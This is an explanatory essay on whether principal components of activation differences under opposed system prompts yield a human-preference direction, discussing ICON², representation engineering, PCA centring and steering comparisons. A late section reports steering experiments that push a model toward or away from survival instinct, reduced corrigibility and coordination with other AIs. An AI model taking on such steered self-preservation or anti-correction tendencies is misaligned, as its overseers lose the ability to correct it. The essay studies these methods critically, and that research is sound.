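# Does the first principal component of contrasting activations recover a human-preference direction?

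## Activations, directions and the claim in question

A preference direction is a direction in the space of a language model's activations (its internal numbers) that researchers take to represent what people like in a response. AI alignment researchers use these directions to score text and to change what a model writes. A common way to find one is to run the model on many requests under two opposed system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's request), one asking for a good quality and the other for its opposite. For each request, the researcher subtracts the activations under the bad prompt from those under the good one, then takes the first principal component of all the differences. It remains unsettled whether the result represents human preference or something else that differs between the two prompts.

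### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It does this in a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token from the layer below, adjusts the lists and passes them up. The list at one layer and one token position is an activation. It usually has a few thousand entries, so it can be pictured as a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) labels each activation with its layer, its place inside the layer and its token position, because the same sentence produces different numbers at each of them. In a model that writes from left to right, the activation at a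 token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt.

The idea that a property corresponds to a direction in this space predates today's models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces much of its appeal to a 2013 finding about the vectors that small language models assign to words. The step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". If so, the shared step is a gender direction, and adding it to the vector for "king" should give a vector close to the one for "queen".

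A direction is an arrow of length one (a unit vector) that keeps the orientation of a step in activation space and discards its size. The dot product of an activation and a direction, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, gives how far the activation lies along that direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a layer's activation as a point that lies at varying distances along thousands of directions at once. The same activation could represent the text's language, topic and tone and, if the idea extends that far, how helpful a response the model is about to write.

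The evidence on how far the idea extends is mixed. One set of word vectors solved 75% of the problems on an early test of "a is to b as c is to what?" but less than 30% on a larger one. Researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in an addition problem along a spiral; no single direction captures either. The result can also depend on how the property is defined. When Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers that predict a property from the activations) on a model of the board game Othello, the probes told black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%.

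Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody can test the statement "models represent properties as directions" until someone names the model, the layer, the property and the data. This requirement is especially hard to meet for human preference, which is much vaguer than the gender of a noun. Their catalogue of reported directions includes sentiment, honesty, refusal and sycophancy, but has no entry for human preference as a whole.

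They also separate two things that the literature often runs together: whether an outsider can read a property off the activations, and whether the model's own later computation uses it. Steering is the usual way to get at the question of use. It means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model is writing:

new activation = old activation + γ × direction

A positive γ should push the text toward the property and a negative γ away from it. If the text does not change, the direction may only correlate with the property, in which case a probe can detect it but the model does not use it.

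### Cosine similarity and principal components

To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the dot product, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For two arrows 60 degrees apart, it is 0.5.

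In thousands of dimensions, unlike on paper, almost any two random directions are close to perpendicular. With 4,000 dimensions, the cosine between them is typically around 0.016 in magnitude. Lee and colleagues recount that one group reported near-perpendicular directions for unrelated concepts as a sign of meaningful structure, and that others then pointed out that random concepts look much the same. A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence of anything. A cosine near 1 is unlikely to arise by chance, so it needs an explanation, but the cosine alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

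The other mathematical idea is the principal component. Suppose a botanist measures the length and width of several hundred leaves and plots each leaf as a point. Long leaves tend to be wide, so the points form a stretched, tilted cloud. The botanist draws a straight line through the middle of the cloud, moves each point onto the line at a right angle, and measures how widely the points spread along it. The spread changes as the line rotates, and the orientation with the greatest spread is the first principal component, or PC1. *It's a long way to the top (if you wanna biplot)*, a tutorial on plotting such components, also explains them by rotating a line, and in its two-dimensional example PC1 accounts for about 96% of the variance.

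PC1 is a pair of weights whose squares add up to one. If the weights for the leaves are 0.8 for length and 0.6 for width, a leaf that is 5 cm longer and 2 cm wider than average gets a score of 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2. The calculation picks the weights that make these scores vary as much as possible, usually after subtracting the average leaf, which is called centring. The same method works with thousands of dimensions, but nobody can check the result by eye. The sign of PC1 is arbitrary because weights of −0.8 and −0.6 describe the same line, so somebody has to decide which end is "large".

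The calculation of PC1 does not depend on what the botanist hoped to learn. For the leaves, PC1 is roughly overall size. If the botanist was looking for disease, and diseased leaves are only slightly narrower than healthy ones, disease barely affects PC1, however many leaves are measured. The same holds when each point is a difference vector, meaning one request's activation under the good prompt minus its activation under the bad prompt. PC1 is then the line along which those differences vary most, and the researcher who wrote the prompts supplies the label "helpfulness" or "preference".

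### Why look for preference inside the model

Developers mostly use comparisons to teach language models what people want. A judge picks the better of two responses to the same request, and the chosen and rejected responses form a preference pair. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such pairs to fit a reward model, a second network that scores responses, and then train the language model to write responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model, making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

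Both routes have drawbacks. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe RLHF as complex, unstable in training and sensitive to its settings, and say it requires training other networks besides the language model. The simpler methods expose the model directly to any errors in the pairs. For instance, dull or very short responses that recur in a dataset can bias the model.

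The pairs are also expensive to produce. Human annotation is slow and costly, so many teams use a strong model such as GPT-4 or a reward model to judge the responses. Even then, two random responses to a request may hardly differ in quality, so developers have to generate several to get a usable pair. *ICON²* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method, which generates the two responses by steering in opposite directions, with a standard one that samples five responses per request and uses a reward model to choose between them. For Llama3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, it puts the computing cost at about $149 for steering and $270 for sampling. Both sums are small, and neither includes payment for human annotators to judge the pairs, so the difference measures savings in computing rather than in human labour.

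The term "human preference" has also become less precise as other judges have replaced humans. Liu and colleagues train on UltraFeedback and describe its pairs as human preference responses, while Chen and colleagues use the same dataset as a baseline and describe GPT-4 as the annotator. A direction that agrees with these labels therefore directly reflects GPT-4's judgments.

If the model already has a usable representation of better and worse, developers could read it out directly and skip most of this work. The approach comes from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, October 2023), which used PC1 of activation differences to find directions for concepts such as honesty. Two months later Liu and colleagues extended it from single concepts to human preference, but they first trained their models on preference pairs, and they used the activation differences directly instead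 of PC1. Chen and colleagues returned to PC1 and dropped the labelled pairs from the extraction, so only the wording of the two prompts defines "preferred".

### The claim, and two ways for it to fail

The case for the PC1 procedure rests on a claim with three parts:

1. **Existence.** The model represents human preference, or an ingredient of it such as helpfulness, as a direction in its activations.
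2. **Recovery.** PC1 of the difference vectors is that direction, up to its sign.
3. **Robustness.** The result does not depend much on which instructions, or how many, the researcher uses to compute it. (An instruction is a single user request, such as a question or a task.)

The success with honesty does not show that a preference direction exists, since evidence that a model represents one property as a direction is no evidence that it represents another that way. Researchers also disagree somewhat about which models could have a preference direction. Liu and colleagues argue that a model with only pre-training or simple fine-tuning needs explicit teaching about human preferences before its activations will show them. The two main models that Chen and colleagues set out to align had been through this kind of simple fine-tuning. Either the teaching is less necessary than Liu and colleagues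 thought, or the contrasting prompts bring out something other than preference in general.

A method can fail to recover a human-preference direction even if one exists. Models seem to represent more properties than their activations have dimensions, so the directions for those properties overlap. Researchers call this superposition. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) argues that, as a result, even when a concept is present as a direction, the direction extracted from a finite set of contrasts may include other factors that occur alongside it. For example, a prompt that asks for a good assistant may also produce a polite tone and a longer answer, and arithmetic on the activation differences cannot determine which of these a person would have cared about.

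Chen and colleagues changed the size and the source of their instruction set and got nearly the same directions each time, and they describe the extraction as highly robust. This is direct evidence of robustness, but it doesn't establish recovery, because even if the directions reflect something real, it need not be preference.

A measurement can be consistent and still be wrong. *Replicability. Politics and Poetics of Accountability, Validation and Legitimation* borrows an example from the methodologists Edward Carmines and Richard Zeller, a yardstick that is really 40 inches long and so makes everybody shorter by the same proportion. Repeating the measurement won't reveal the error, but using a second yardstick or measuring an object of known length will. Methodologists call this kind of consistency reliability. For an extracted direction the matching term is stability, which means that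 the extraction gives nearly the same direction when the data change. Validity is the further property that the direction represents what its name claims.

The scale and the yardstick still measure weight and height, so a little arithmetic could correct their readings. A direction can measure the wrong thing entirely. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, a paper on memory research, offers a closer comparison, in which someone uses a measuring tape to find the colour of a table. The tape gives the same reading every time, but the reading has nothing to do with colour. If PC1 represents politeness, or the difference between two particular sentences in a system prompt, a thousand more requests under the same two prompts will just estimate politeness, or that difference, more precisely.

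If the direction changed substantially with each new batch of requests, it could hardly represent one fixed property, so instability would be strong evidence against the procedure. But stability alone doesn't show that the direction represents human preference. Testing that requires an independent measure. The obvious candidate is a set of choices people have made between responses, provided those choices weren't used to compute the direction.

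## How a preference direction is extracted

ICON² uses no such choices. Chen and colleagues wrote eight system prompts by hand, ran the model on ordinary requests, and computed the directions from its activations with arithmetic.

### Four criteria and eight prompts

Chen and colleagues split human preference into four criteria rather than looking for a single direction for all of it. The criteria are honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and "general", a broader one added to cover whatever the other three leave out. Each criterion has a positive prompt and a negative one.

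| Criterion | Positive prompt | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | "You are a helpful assistant." | "You are a helpless assistant." |
| Honesty | "You are an honest assistant." | "You are a dishonest assistant." |
| Harmlessness | "You are a harmless assistant." | "You are a harmful assistant." |
| General | Begins "You are a good, respectful and honest assistant." | Begins "You are a bad, disrespectful and dishonest assistant." |

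"Helpless" is an odd choice because it means unable to cope with the task, and an unhelpful assistant may be perfectly capable. Chen and colleagues write "unhelpful" when they discuss a different method later in the paper, so they may have meant the two words to be interchangeable. The calculation returns a direction for whatever difference the two words make to the activations, even if the prompts aren't true opposites.

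The general prompts are much longer. The positive one lists fourteen qualities that responses should have, among them helpful, truthful, interesting, agreeable and "role consistent". It also tells the model to explain what is wrong with a nonsensical question instead of answering it, and never to share false information. The negative prompt lists fourteen opposites and tells the model to answer nonsensical questions anyway, with false information "when necessary". The prompts also differ in phrasing and length. Responses "should be" helpful under the positive prompt but only "might be" useless under the negative one, and the positive prompt has four sentences to the negative prompt's three.

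### From prompts to directions

To build the feature dataset, Chen and colleagues picked 1,024 instructions at random from Alpaca, a public dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. For each of the four criteria, they run the model on every instruction twice, once with the positive prompt placed before it and once with the negative prompt, which makes 8,192 runs in total. The model only reads the input and doesn't write a response, which is partly why the whole extraction takes just 2.2 hours of processor time.

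In each run, Chen and colleagues record the activation of the last token at every layer. Since the instruction comes after the system prompt, the two runs end in exactly the same text. If the activations at the last token differ, the cause must lie in the system prompt. For instruction i, criterion c and layer l, the difference vector is

v(i, c, l) = h⁺(i, c, l) − h⁻(i, c, l)

where h⁺ is the last token's activation under the positive prompt and h⁻ is the one under the negative prompt.

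For each criterion and layer, this gives 1,024 difference vectors. The direction is their first principal component:

u(c, l) = PC1 of { v(1, c, l), v(2, c, l), …, v(1024, c, l) }

Written out, u is the unit vector that makes the following sum as large as possible:

Σᵢ (u · (vᵢ − v̄))²

Here v̄ is the average of the difference vectors, and subtracting it centres them. Without centring, the sum is Σᵢ (u · vᵢ)².

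Chen and colleagues don't say which of these two sums they use. The choice could matter a lot, because centring removes whatever the 1,024 difference vectors have in common, including any effect a prompt has equally on every request. They also don't explain how they choose the sign of PC1, although the later steps rely on knowing which end is the helpful one.

The method extracts one direction per criterion per layer. Llama3-8B has 32 layers, so the four criteria produce 128 directions of 4,096 numbers each. Chen and colleagues never merge the four criteria into one vector, so "the preference direction" is shorthand for this whole collection.

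### What the directions are for

Chen and colleagues use the directions to build a dataset of preference pairs, first to select the requests and then to write the responses.

The requests come from a model too. Chat models learn from conversations in a fixed format, with markers that show where the user's message begins. If the input stops at that point, the model continues by writing a plausible user message. Chen and colleagues collected a million instructions in this way and kept the 100,000 that scored highest on what they call inherent consistency. To calculate it, they run the model on an instruction, take the dot product of its activation with the criterion's direction at each layer, and average over all N layers:

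consistency(i, c) = (1/N) Σₗ h(i, l) · u(c, l)

Each instruction has four such scores, one per criterion. The highest score determines whether the instruction stays in the dataset and which criterion the model will use for the responses. For example, Chen and colleagues expect a question about the model number of Xiaomi's latest phone to exercise honesty, while a request for sorting code mainly exercises helpfulness.

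The score has weaknesses as a measure of this. It uses the activations for a request, before any response exists, so it can't measure whether people would like the answer. The dot products are also not scaled, so layers with larger activations have more influence on the average. The selection depends on the highest of four numbers, so if one direction had the wrong sign, it would favour the instructions that lie furthest the wrong way along that direction.

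For each remaining instruction, the model writes two responses while the researchers steer it by adding γ × u(c, l) at every token in layers 10 to 20, where c is the winning criterion. They set γ to 0.1 for the response they will label as chosen and −0.05 for the one they will label as rejected. They then use the pairs as training data for DPO.

Chen and colleagues used a trained judge to set the two values of γ, but not to calculate the directions. They used the directions to steer responses at strengths from 0.01 to 0.5, both positively and negatively, and scored the results with ArmoRM, a reward model that rates responses on 19 criteria, including helpfulness, honesty and verbosity. The average score of the positively steered responses peaked at 0.1. For the negative value, they wanted the chosen response to beat the rejected one in more than 90% of pairs without making the rejected response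 worse than necessary. A value of −0.05 met this goal, with the chosen response winning 93.5% of pairs. This also suggests that they got the sign right, at least as measured by ArmoRM.

A simpler way to get two responses of different quality is to have the model answer once under the good prompt and once under the bad one. Chen and colleagues reject this method because the responses may differ in superficial ways. For example, a model might keep writing that it is happy to help under the helpful prompt and give curt answers under the other, and DPO would then train the model to adopt these habits. When they tried the method, models in training could distinguish chosen from rejected responses in 97–98% of cases after 100 steps, compared with 68–71% for steered pairs. The researchers interpret the fast rise as a sign that the models had found a shortcut.

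This argument also raises a problem for the directions themselves, because extracting them relies on the same kind of opposed prompts that Chen and colleagues distrust as a source of text. Steering may well produce subtler differences, and the lower accuracy is consistent with that, but the directions could still include the same superficial habits.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose one of the requests in the feature dataset is "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?" This invented example uses activations with only three numbers, and "unhelpful" instead of "helpless" to make the contrast clear.

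The researcher runs the request after "You are a helpful assistant" and again after "You are an unhelpful assistant". Both times, the model reads as far as the question mark and stops. At layer 15, the last token's activations might be:

- helpful prompt: (2.1, 0.4, −1.0)
- unhelpful prompt: (1.3, 0.9, −1.2)
- difference vector: (0.8, −0.5, 0.2)

Each of the other 1,023 requests also has a difference vector. The researcher combines all the vectors, calculates PC1, and chooses its sign so that it points toward the helpful side. Suppose the result is the unit vector (0.8, −0.6, 0).

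Later, the model writes the same question about candle wax while generating instructions. The researcher runs the question without either prompt, and the activation at layer 15 is (1.7, 0.6, −1.1). Its dot product with the direction is 0.8 × 1.7 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.0. The researcher averages this with the values from the other layers to get the helpfulness score. This score is the highest of the four criteria and is high enough to keep the question.

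The model now answers the prompt twice. If the activation of some token at layer 15 is (1.5, 0.2, −0.9), steering changes it to (1.58, 0.14, −0.9) for the chosen response and (1.46, 0.23, −0.9) for the rejected one. Steering also shifts the activations at the other controlled layers, and does so for each new token. If steering works as intended, the chosen response explains how to scrape off the wax and iron the cloth through paper, and the rejected one is vague or tells the user to buy a new tablecloth. The first response enters the dataset as "chosen" because the researcher steered it with a positive γ, without anyone reading the two responses to see which is better.

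### The reading method of Zou and colleagues

Chen and colleagues say they follow Zou and colleagues in computing the directions, but the original reading method has two versions, and ICON² does not quite match either.

One version is for concepts, such as truthfulness or happiness. The researchers take a set of texts, which they call stimuli, and place each one inside a question about the concept. Typically, they ask the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in a statement and end the prompt with "The amount of truthfulness is". They record the activation at the last token, just before the model would give its answer.

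They then pair the stimuli in order, the first with the second and the third with the fourth, so the two texts in a pair may be unrelated. For each pair, they subtract one activation from the other and normalise the difference. They then compute PC1 from these differences. If the order is random, the more truthful text comes first in about half the pairs and second in the rest, so the differences point both ways and their average is close to zero.

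Zou and colleagues call this method unsupervised because finding PC1 requires no labels, although they use labels afterwards to choose its sign. In one of their truthfulness tests, they used 25 labelled examples to choose both the sign and the best layer.

Their main text recommends pairing stimuli that are alike except for the concept, but their appendix reports that random pairs often work well enough. For the concept of power, they got directions that generalised better when they used labelled rankings to pair scenarios with very different amounts of power. The main text recommends using 5 to 128 stimuli, while the appendix recommends 5 to 128 pairs, which would be up to 256 stimuli. Both are far fewer than the 1,024 instructions in ICON².

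The other version is for what Zou and colleagues call functions, meaning things the model does, such as being honest or following instructions. Here they already use opposed prompts. For honesty, they tell the model to pretend to be an honest person in one run and a dishonest person in the other, and the same true statement follows both times. They read the activations throughout this statement, on the grounds that a model has to engage with the function at every token it writes. The inputs to the PC1 calculation are

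(−1)ⁱ × (A⁺ − A⁻)

where A⁺ and A⁻ are the activations under the two prompts. The factor (−1)ⁱ reverses every other difference, which brings their average close to zero, as random ordering does for concepts. Centring then has little to remove.

The honesty direction distinguished new examples of the honest and dishonest instructions with over 90% accuracy. This shows that it can detect which instruction the model received, the same difference the researchers used to find it. They also applied it to stories in which the model had a reason to lie but no instruction to, and showed a visible contrast between an honest answer and a dishonest one. This result is more relevant to honesty itself, but they illustrated it with only a couple of stories, which is weak evidence.

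ICON² resembles the version for functions, with two changes. Chen and colleagues read the activation at the end of the request instead of during a response, so the direction can only reflect the model's state before it starts to write. They also always subtract negative from positive instead of alternating the sign. *Why Representation Engineering Works* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, also applies PCA to differences that are all positive minus negative.

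The change does harm only if the differences are centred, as they are in at least one widely applicable version of the code. *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (Shen, 2024), adapted from the program of Zou and colleagues, subtracts the average from the inputs before calculating PC1. If the inputs are plain differences, this removes their average, and with it any effect that the prompts have equally on all requests. Shen's code also sets the sign automatically. It counts how often the example with the positive label has the highest score in its group and how often it has the lowest, and reverses the direction if the lowest is more common.

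The general approach is still in use. In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) steer models toward 31 values, including benevolence and honour, and offer PCA as one of three ways to find the directions. The other two are averaging and a probe-based method, which is their default. They say PCA identifies the main axis that separates positive from negative examples, which is true only if the difference between them is also the largest source of variation.

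### Four ways to form a contrast

Besides using opposed prompts or random pairs, researchers can subtract the activations for a rejected response from those for a chosen one, or compare two copies of a multiple-choice question that end in different answer letters. The arithmetic is nearly the same for all four methods, but the difference vectors contain different information.

| Contrast | What stays the same | What varies | Who decides which side is better |
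|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed system prompts before the same instruction | The instruction, including the last token | The prompt's meaning, wording and sometimes length | The author of the prompts |
| Randomly paired stimuli | The question around each stimulus | Topic, wording and length, and perhaps the amount of the concept | Nobody at first; labels settle the sign afterwards |
| Chosen and rejected responses | The request | The whole response, including quality, length, tone and layout | A person or a judge model |
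| The same question with different answer letters | The question and the answer options | The final letter and the option it stands for | The author of the question |

Opposed prompts give the tightest control over the request. The difference vector for the candle wax question can't reflect the topic of candles, except where the two prompts lead the model to treat candles differently. The weakness is that every pair uses the same two prompts. If "helpless" affects the activations because it is an unusual word in a system prompt, that effect will be present in all 1,024 pairs.

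Random pairs have roughly the opposite problem, because they differ in many unrelated ways. One pair may differ in topic, such as volcanoes and tax law, and the next in length. No single accident of wording is shared by the whole set, but all these differences add to the variation that PC1 measures. The method works if the surrounding question makes the concept a larger source of variation than any of them. Zou and colleagues found some support for this with pairs of scenarios in which one is more pleasant than the other. Their direction was much less accurate at picking the more pleasant scenario when they left out the question about happiness and showed the model only the scenarios.

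Contrasting chosen and rejected responses captures somebody's judgment of actual text, but also everything else that differs between the two responses. If the judges tend to choose longer answers, many pairs will differ in length in the same direction, even if the judges don't care about length itself.

The texts in a contrasting pair differ least when only the answer letter changes. Suppose a question asks how an assistant should respond to a false claim and offers two options, (A) to correct it and (B) to agree with it. One copy of the question ends with A and the other with B, and the rest of the text is identical. But if correcting the claim is always option A, the direction may only represent the letter A. Researchers can break this link by swapping the options in half of the questions, although the two letters still differ within every pair.

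### Where the preference comes from in ICON²

The ICON² extraction uses no human choices between responses. The Alpaca instructions are requests without ratings, the model produces no responses at this stage, and the label "positive" applies to a prompt, not a response. Chen and colleagues defined the direction by deciding that people prefer assistants that fit their four positive prompts.

People still influence the direction indirectly, because the model learned from text they wrote, and its activations for the word "helpful" presumably depend on how they use that word. One could argue that this is a better source than a few hired annotators. Zou and colleagues similarly argue that working without labels avoids annotation bias. But the bias of whoever writes the prompts takes its place, and in ICON² the direction depends heavily on a few words. For example, the general prompt asks for responses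 that are both truthful and agreeable. People who ask for feedback on a bad poem may have to choose between the two, and different people will choose differently. The prompt doesn't specify which quality should take priority, and the extraction includes no data that could determine this.

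## When the first principal component matches the intended shift

The first principal component (PC1) of the difference vectors can point along their average or nearly at a right angle to it, depending largely on whether the researcher subtracts that average before computing PC1. Many papers omit this detail.

Let m be the average difference vector, which is the average shift that the good prompt produces relative to the bad one across requests. We use m to stand for the intended shift. This is generous, because m also includes any incidental feature that the prompts change consistently. But a direction that doesn't match m fails to capture even the average effect of the prompts, let alone the part of it that people would prefer.

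### Centred and uncentred components

Let S be the covariance matrix of the difference vectors. Its diagonal entries are the variances of each coordinate across requests, and its other entries are the covariances between pairs of coordinates. Let mmᵀ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the ith and jth entries of m.

Take any unit vector u and project all n difference vectors onto it. The projections have an average of u · m and a variance of uᵀSu. For any set of numbers, the average square equals the variance plus the square of the average, so

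(1/n) Σᵢ (u · vᵢ)² = uᵀSu + (u · m)² = uᵀ(S + mmᵀ)u

Uncentred PCA maximises this quantity. Centring subtracts m from every vᵢ first, which makes the average projection zero and leaves only uᵀSu.

Both problems ask for the unit vector u that maximises uᵀMu for some symmetric matrix M. Setting the gradient of uᵀMu − λ(uᵀu − 1) to zero gives

Mu = λu

A vector that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of M: M scales it by λ, its eigenvalue, without changing its direction. At an eigenvector, uᵀMu equals λ, so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the maximum. Uncentred PC1 is therefore the top eigenvector of S + mmᵀ, and centred PC1 is the top eigenvector of S.

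The average shift doesn't appear in S. If the good prompt's effect increased by the same amount on every request, centred PC1 would not change, however large the increase.

Uncentred PC1 points exactly along m under two conditions. The variation along m must be uncorrelated with the variation in other directions, and the squared length of m plus the variance along it must exceed the variance in every other direction. If the variations are correlated, PC1 tilts away from m, but the tilt shrinks as m gets longer.

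Centred PC1 also points along m if the strength of the system prompt's effect varies more between requests than anything else does, because the direction of greatest variance is then the direction of the effect. For example, the system prompt might make a big difference to a request for tax advice and almost none to "What is 2 + 2?" Centred PCA therefore works best when the effect is uneven, and it fails completely when the effect is the same for every request.

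### A worked example

Suppose that activations have only two dimensions, one for helpfulness and one for the length of the coming answer. Across requests, the difference vectors have the covariance matrix

S = [[1, 1.5], [1.5, 4]]

The shift in helpfulness has a variance of 1, and the shift in length has a variance of 4. Their covariance is 1.5, so requests with a larger shift in helpfulness also tend to have a larger shift in length. Let m be (3, 0), so the good prompt adds 3 to helpfulness on average and leaves the average length unchanged.

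The eigenvalues of S solve λ² − 5λ + 1.75 = 0, which gives 4.62 and 0.38. Centred PC1 is the eigenvector for 4.62, which is proportional to (1, 2.41) and lies 67.5 degrees from m. It is mostly a length direction, even though the prompts don't change length on average.

Without centring, the matrix is S + mmᵀ = [[10, 1.5], [1.5, 4]]. Its top eigenvalue is 10.35, and the corresponding eigenvector is proportional to (1, 0.24), about 13 degrees from m. But if the average shift m is only (1, 0), the matrix is [[2, 1.5], [1.5, 4]] and the top eigenvector is about 62 degrees from m, hardly better than with centring.

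| Calculation | Average shift | Angle between PC1 and m | PC1's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | (3, 0) or (1, 0) | 67.5° | 92% |
| Uncentred | (3, 0) | 13° | 74% |
| Uncentred | (1, 0) | 62° | 80% |

With this S, the average shift has to be about 1.7 for uncentred PC1 to come within 45 degrees of it, and about 4.5 to come within 5 degrees. Skipping centring helps only if the prompts' average effect is large compared with the variation between requests.

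The angle affects how much steering for helpfulness also changes length. Raising helpfulness by 3 takes a step of 7.8 along the centred PC1, which changes length by 7.2. Along the uncentred PC1 for m = (3, 0), the same rise takes a step of 3.1 and changes length by 0.7. Both directions raise helpfulness, so a researcher can't identify which one they have from a rise in helpfulness alone.

A high share of explained variance doesn't show that PC1 is close to m, although researchers often cite it as a sign that PC1 has captured something important. The share is the top eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. In the last column of the table, the direction furthest from m has the highest share and the closest has the lowest. For centred PCA, the share depends only on S, so it gives no information about m. For uncentred PCA, a high share could mean that m is large or that one incidental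 feature varies a lot. The cosine similarity between PC1 and m is a better check.

### Random order and the sign

Zou and colleagues use random pairing and alternating signs, which make centring harmless. Reversing a difference vector changes the sign of its projection but not the square, since (−u · vᵢ)² = (u · vᵢ)². The reversals therefore shrink the average but leave the matrix S + mmᵀ unchanged. With 1,024 vectors in random order, centring removes on average about a thousandth of mmᵀ.

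EasySteer, a steering toolkit by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), gets the same result without randomness. Its "Center PCA" option subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both activations. This leaves half the difference vector and its negative, so every pair enters the calculation in both orders. The toolkit's other option, "Diff PCA", applies PCA directly to the positive-minus-negative differences. If the PCA routine centres its input, the two options return the top eigenvectors of different matrices. The formula for Diff PCA doesn't specify whether the input is centred.

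Many PCA routines, including Shen's, subtract the average before computing the first principal component (PC1). The standard routine in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, always does this, so anyone who gives it plain differences between activations gets centred PC1, perhaps without realising it.

It isn't clear whether Chen and colleagues centred the differences in ICON². They describe PC1 as the direction of maximal variance. Variance strictly means spread around the average, which implies centring, but people also use the word loosely for the uncentred version. If the researchers ran the unmodified differences through a standard PCA routine, which subtracts the average, their directions show how the prompts' effect varies between requests and leave out the average effect.

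The researcher has to set the sign of PC1 afterwards, because u and −u give the same sum of squares with or without centring. This is usually done by comparing PC1 with the labelled activations. In *Neuron-Aware Data Selection in Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) reverse PC1 if its dot product with the mean difference is negative, though their description of the method doesn't mention centring. EasySteer uses an equivalent test, comparing the average projections of the positive and negative activations. In *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark for the side effects of steering, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) also align PC1 with the positive class.

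This rule is unreliable when PC1 is almost perpendicular to m, because their dot product is then close to zero and using a few different requests could change its sign. ICON² requires 128 sign choices, and a wrong sign at some of the steered layers would partly cancel the effect of the others. The reward model's scores support the signs overall, but not each one individually. The rule also requires calculating m, which is itself the main alternative to PC1.

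### The case for the mean difference

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that m is the best steering vector in one specific sense. Suppose a researcher wants a single vector s that, when added to each negative activation, brings it as close as possible to its positive partner. The average squared error is

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − s‖² = trace(S) + ‖m − s‖²

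where trace(S) is the sum of the variances. The researcher has no control over trace(S), so the error is smallest when s = m. In the worked example with m = (3, 0), the error is 14 without steering and 5 with s = m. A step of the best possible length along PC1 reduces it to 5.5 if PC1 is uncentred, but only to 12.7 if it is centred.

The theorem holds for almost any set of pairs, but it defines success narrowly, in terms of squared distance between activations, with every dimension weighted equally and one fixed vector used for all examples. This definition doesn't include text, behaviour or human judgment. If positive examples are consistently longer, the best vector by this definition includes the extra length. The theorem also concerns moving negative examples toward positive ones, and the same vector may do harm when the model already behaves as desired.

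Im and Li tested their result on Llama-2-7B-chat with multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), refusing requests and awareness of being an AI. Each pair consisted of the same question ending in two different answer letters. They added the steering vectors at layer 13 and used separate validation questions to choose each method's multiplier from six values between 0.5 and 3. They then repeated the experiment with negative multipliers, which should make the behaviour less common.

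| Behaviour | Mean difference, toward | Mean difference, away | PC1, toward | PC1, away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 74 | 10 | 48 | 18 |
| Corrigibility | 90 | 16 | 68 | 48 |
| One-boxing | 64 | 24 | 48 | 40 |
| Refusal | 90 | 20 | 64 | 64 |
| Self-awareness | 80 | 12 | 32 | 36 |
| Survival instinct | 64 | 18 | 58 | 30 |
| Wealth seeking | 62 | 28 | 56 | 48 |

The numbers are the percentage of questions on which the model chose the answer that matched the behaviour. (One-boxing is a choice in a well-known decision puzzle.) The mean difference steered the model better than PC1 on all seven behaviours, both toward the behaviour and away from it. It also beat a trained classifier and PC1 of the activations themselves. For refusal, steering with PC1 gave 64% in both directions, so the vector seems to have had little effect. For self-awareness, steering toward the behaviour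 with PC1 produced slightly fewer matching answers than steering away from it.

The mean difference was less dominant when the model wrote free answers and GPT-4 rated them. It came first on four behaviours and the classifier on the other three. The difference in ratings between positive and negative steering with PC1 never exceeded about half a point on a ten-point scale, and for three behaviours it had the wrong sign.

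However, on questions where the unsteered model already favoured the right answer, the mean difference reduced the average probability of that answer for every behaviour, including by 53 percentage points for survival instinct and 44 for corrigibility. PC1 raised it by 6 points for survival instinct and lowered it by 1 for corrigibility. Im and Li conclude that the mean difference vector fixes negative examples, as designed, but can damage the rest.

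### How much of the gap comes from centring?

Im and Li illustrate the weakness of PC1 with an ideal case in which every difference vector is identical, and write that PC1 is then undefined because there is no variance. This is true only if the differences are centred, which implies that Im and Li centre them. Without centring, the matrix is just mmᵀ, because S is zero, and PC1 recovers the direction of m perfectly. Im and Li also subtract negative from positive in every pair, so centring removes the mean difference. Zou and colleagues avoid this by alternating the signs. Im and Li's plot for corrigibility fits this explanation, because the positive and negative activations separate along a line almost perpendicular to PC1.

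A second possible cause is scale. Im and Li give PC1 a length of one and allow a multiplier of at most 3, while the mean difference keeps its natural length. If that length is well above 3, PC1 may have failed partly because it shifted the activations too little. In the free-answer test, the multipliers were only +1 and −1. Im and Li recognise that scale holds back the classifier, but they don't report a comparison in which the mean difference and PC1 have equal lengths, or one with uncentred PC1. Their results therefore count against centred PC1 at the strengths they used, but don't show how much of the gap would remain in a fairer comparison.

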